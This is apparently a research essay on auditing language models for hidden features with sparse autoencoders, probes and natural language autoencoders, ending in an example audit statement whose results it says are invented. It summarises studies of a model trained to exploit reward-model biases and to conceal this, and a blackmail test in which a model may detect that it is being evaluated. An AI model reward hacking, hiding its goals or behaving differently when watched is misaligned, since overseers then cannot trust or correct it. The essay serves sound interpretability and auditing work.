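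Even with a fixed threshold, the count can depend on the order in which she compares latents. To build a pool of unique latents, Gerasimov and colleagues went through the runs in order and added a latent only if its similarity to everything already in the pool was below 0.7. For example, three latents might lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Neighbours then have a similarity of 0.77, and the outer two 0.17. If the 0-degree latent comes first, it excludes only the 40-degree one, so the pool ends up with two latents. If the 40-degree latent comes first, it excludes both others, leaving one in the pool.

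New latents also need not represent new features. They may be compositions, such as "blue square", of concepts that an earlier dictionary had, or different ways of dividing a region that earlier runs had captured. For example, latents for the 20 artificial features that shared a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane contains infinitely many directions, so further runs can keep producing "new" latents that add no information.

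In an extreme case, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the latents were unstable. An auditor counting new latents would therefore see a high yield from a network that had learned nothing.

A low yield is not much more informative. Good–Turing assumes independent samples from a single distribution, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes, but the latents in one dictionary are not independent of each other. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that no estimator of the missing mass is reliable for every distribution. More importantly, the estimate covers only latents that this kind of training could produce. A feature too rare for any dictionary of this width to learn has almost no chance of appearing in the next run, so it contributes almost nothing to the missing mass, and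 the yield could fall to zero while the feature is still absent from every dictionary.

Training with a new seed takes as much compute as the original run, and training at a new width may take more. Comparing the resulting latents takes little compute because it uses only their directions and no text. The auditor can therefore use the yield to decide whether more runs are worthwhile, but she can't use it to determine whether the model has the feature.

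She could also use the extra runs to build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. Its best single latents detected known concepts with 67% accuracy, compared with 66% for an ordinary SAE. But their method discards the latents that reappear less often, so it could throw away the one that matched a rare concept.

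### Positive controls

A set of positive controls measures how often a search fails, which makes it the most useful of the four rules. The auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Choose concepts that the model is known to represent, on evidence other than a latent. A probe that detects the concept would do.
2. Write down the dictionaries, the ranking method and the match criterion.
3. Run exactly the same search on the controls and on the target.
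4. Count how many controls the search missed.

If the search misses a share $m$ of such concepts, the chance that it finds all $n$ controls is

$$(1 - m)^n$$

With $m = 0.05$ and $n = 59$, this is 4.8%. So if she finds all 59, she can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. To rule out other miss rates at the same confidence, she would need:

| Miss rate to rule out | Controls needed if none are missed | Controls needed if one is missed |
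|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

This gives her a value for the joint detection probability $D$ in the calculation from the previous section. If she starts with a 20% probability that the feature exists, and her search would find it 95% of the time, an empty result lowers that probability to about 1.2%. With the 60% detection rate of the London borough search, an empty result would lower it only to about 9%.

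The researcher has to fix the search in advance, or she could adjust it until the controls passed. If she misses three controls, lowers the similarity threshold, and then finds them, the count of controls found no longer measures how the search performs on a concept she hasn't tuned it for. She can tune on one set of controls and report results on another. She should also run the search on an untrained dictionary of the same size, since some controls may match by chance.

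The calculation assumes that the controls are independent and resemble the target. Fifty-nine city names would be closer to one test repeated than to 59 independent tests. They would also be much too easy to find. For example, Neuronpedia has a latent that GPT-4o mini labelled as responding to references to London, from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for layer 9 of Llama 3.1 8B. Its listed activation rate is 0.011%, or about one token in 9,000. Finding the London feature would be little evidence that a search could find one a thousand times rarer.

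A search can miss a rare concept at any dictionary width if the text sample is too small. The same page lists Neuronpedia's sample for this dictionary as 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, about 3.1 million tokens in all. At its listed rate, the London latent would activate about 350 times in a sample that size. A latent that activates once in ten million tokens would have a 73% chance of never activating, in which case an auditor relying on the sample would have no examples to judge it by.

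The controls should therefore match the target in frequency and abstraction. For deception, she might use other relations between a reply and its context, such as contradicting an earlier statement, changing the subject or repeating a user's mistake. She can vary how often these appear in her test texts, but not in the SAEs' training text. If she can't estimate the target's frequency, she can't be sure that the match is close.

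A more realistic control is a goal that researchers have planted. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. The model had also learned to conceal this. Its training text included synthetic documents about an invented research paper, which listed biases such as a preference for chocolate in recipes.

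Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on general text and gave it to an AI agent that had to work out why the model behaved oddly. The agent's reports cited latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. Access to the SAE didn't reliably help the agent in any version of the test. Another method did find the concept in the model, so the SAE search failed this control.

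The SAE's training text may explain the failure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in earlier work, auditing agents succeeded when their SAE had trained on the same text as the model, including the documents about the invented paper, and failed when the SAE's training text omitted those documents. If a goal emerged without any text describing it, an auditor might have no such documents to add to the SAE's training text.

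Each planted goal provides only one control, and training 59 models with different hidden goals would be expensive. A sensible compromise would be to estimate the miss rate with many controls that don't require training a new model, then use a few planted goals to check whether that estimate holds for hidden goals. For the other controls, most of the work is writing good examples for each concept, since running them through existing dictionaries takes little compute.

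### Residual check

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and a missing feature could be in the part it leaves out. To look for it there, the auditor computes the reconstruction error

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

for labelled texts and trains a probe on $\mathbf{e}$. She trains another on the full activations $\mathbf{x}$ for comparison. There are three likely outcomes:

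- Both probes work. The layer contains information about the concept, and the dictionary leaves some of it out.
- Only the probe on $\mathbf{x}$ works. The reconstruction probably contains the information, perhaps spread over several latents.
- Neither works. The layer has no linear trace of the concept, or the examples are too few or too poor to reveal one.

The outcome also suggests whether a wider dictionary is likely to help. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error into two parts. They fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activations, which gives

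$$\mathbf{e} = B\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

They call $B\mathbf{x}$ the linear error and the remainder $\mathbf{r}$ the nonlinear error. They fitted $B$ on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested it on the rest. $B\mathbf{x}$ predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary.

In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the linear error shrank as dictionaries got wider, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given L0. In other layers the nonlinear error fell slightly with width, though Engels and colleagues had too few dictionaries there to be sure. Wider and narrower dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens, which is another reason to expect different widths to miss the same things.

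The linear part of a dictionary's error seems to contain more of the features it hasn't yet learned than the nonlinear part does. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a dictionary with about 16,000 latents. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and a language model could describe its latents somewhat more accurately. The nonlinear part may consist largely of mistakes that the original SAE introduces, or of dense structure that sparse latents can't capture.

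These differences are modest, and the nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. If part of an auditor's target is in the nonlinear error, training wider dictionaries at the same L0 probably won't expose it. The curves Engels and colleagues fitted also suggest that some linear error would remain at any width.

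It's tempting to probe the linear error separately, but the result would be almost meaningless. For any probe direction $\mathbf{w}$,

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot B\mathbf{x} = (B^{\top}\mathbf{w}) \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

If $B$ is invertible, a probe on the linear error can do anything a probe on the full activations can do. The auditor would then detect the concept in the linear error even if the dictionary had a perfect latent for it.

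A probe on the whole error can also mislead her by detecting a concept that already has a good latent. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations. If a latent captures 90% of a concept's strength, the remaining 10% is in the error, where a sensitive probe might detect it. She should therefore run the same check on control concepts that have good latents, and treat the target as missing only if the probe scores clearly higher on it than on the controls.

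The residual check is easy to run because it needs only labelled texts and existing dictionaries. But like any probe, it requires someone to supply the labels. An auditor can collect examples of known kinds of lying, but a probe trained on them may not detect a kind that nobody has thought of. If she has good labels, a probe on the full activations tests more directly whether the model represents the concept. The residual check mainly helps her determine whether the dictionaries are the reason a search found nothing.

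### Cross-checks with no width

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither labels nor a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model being studied, one to turn an activation into a short English description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Their finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

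An NLA has no list of latents, so it has no width to set incorrectly. It passed the Claude Haiku 3.5 control that the SAE failed. Its descriptions sometimes mentioned known biases of reward models, and some named the invented study. The NLA had trained on general text without the synthetic documents, but it started as a copy of the model being audited, so it already had some knowledge of those documents.

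The choice of layer still matters. The NLA that revealed the planted concept used activations from just before the middle of the model. The text from NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through didn't mention reward models, although it often mentioned individual biases. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* demonstration offers only layer 53 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama and layer 41 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. If a user finds no mention of deception there, the concept may still be present in another layer.

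NLAs can also miss information in the right layer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of suspicion that the situation was artificial. They used NLAs to read the activations at 50 random tokens in each response. This revealed suspicion less often than reading the response itself, because the passage expressing suspicion was usually a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. Even the activations at tokens next to that passage didn't reveal it.

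Reading every token would help, but each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so this is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. An auditor may be able to reuse an existing NLA, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss in explained variance when an NLA is applied to a lightly fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on.

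Descriptions can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often invent details about the text, and they recommend relying on general themes, especially ones that recur across several tokens. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a scoring model could pick out the true account of an activation. The model picked the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent account with one, two or four false claims, it picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, and chance is 50%. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence for any particular claim in a description.

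Claims about what a model believes are especially hard to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that descriptions mention testing less often when researchers make a test more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this would also happen if the activation represented only the prompt's artificial style and no belief about being tested. The same objection would apply to a description that mentioned deception.

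There is better evidence that NLAs can bring out information a model doesn't report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had Qwen3-8B identify facts such as the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than reading the essay.

An NLA is therefore a useful second search, and its misses probably overlap less with an SAE's than those of a second SAE with a different width would. They still overlap somewhat, because both methods are trained to reduce average reconstruction error, and a rare feature contributes little to that error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor. An auditor who wants to count an NLA's failure to find a feature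 as evidence of absence should run it on the same positive controls as her dictionaries.

### A model audit statement

An audit report should rely mainly on the control results, because they measure how often the search fails. It also has to state all their limitations. The example below uses real Gemma Scope dictionaries, but the results and other details of the search are invented.

| Item | Statement |
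|---|---|
| Model | The chat version of Gemma 2 9B |
| Target | A reply that tells the user something the model has been shown to be false earlier in the conversation |
| Widths | Seven, from 16,384 to 1,048,576; 2.1 million latents in total, of which 1.5 million activated in a sample of 100 million tokens |
| Layers | Residual stream at layer 20 only |
| Sparsity | One dictionary per width, with an L0 between 50 and 80 |
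| Seeds | One |
| Dictionary data | General text, using activations from the base model; no conversations |
| Search data | 500 pairs of deceptive and honest replies for ranking latents, and 100 pairs from other sources for testing them |
| Match criterion | A single latent, among the top 100 at its width, that is more active on the deceptive reply in at least 80 of the 100 test pairs |
| Controls | 59 other relations between a reply and its context, chosen before the search, each detectable by a probe; the search found 57, and untrained dictionaries matched none |
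| Probes for the target | A score of 0.56 on the full activations and 0.52 on the widest dictionary's reconstruction error, where guessing gives 0.5 |
| Not done | No estimate of the target's frequency, and no NLA for this model |

With two misses in 59, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 10%, and the auditor could conclude:

> No single latent in these seven dictionaries met our criterion. We are 95% confident that this search misses no more than about one in ten concepts like our controls, but we do not know how closely the target resembles them. Probes at this layer also found little sign of the target. We make no claim about other layers, combinations of latents, or kinds of deception unlike our examples. We do not conclude that the model has no representation of deception.
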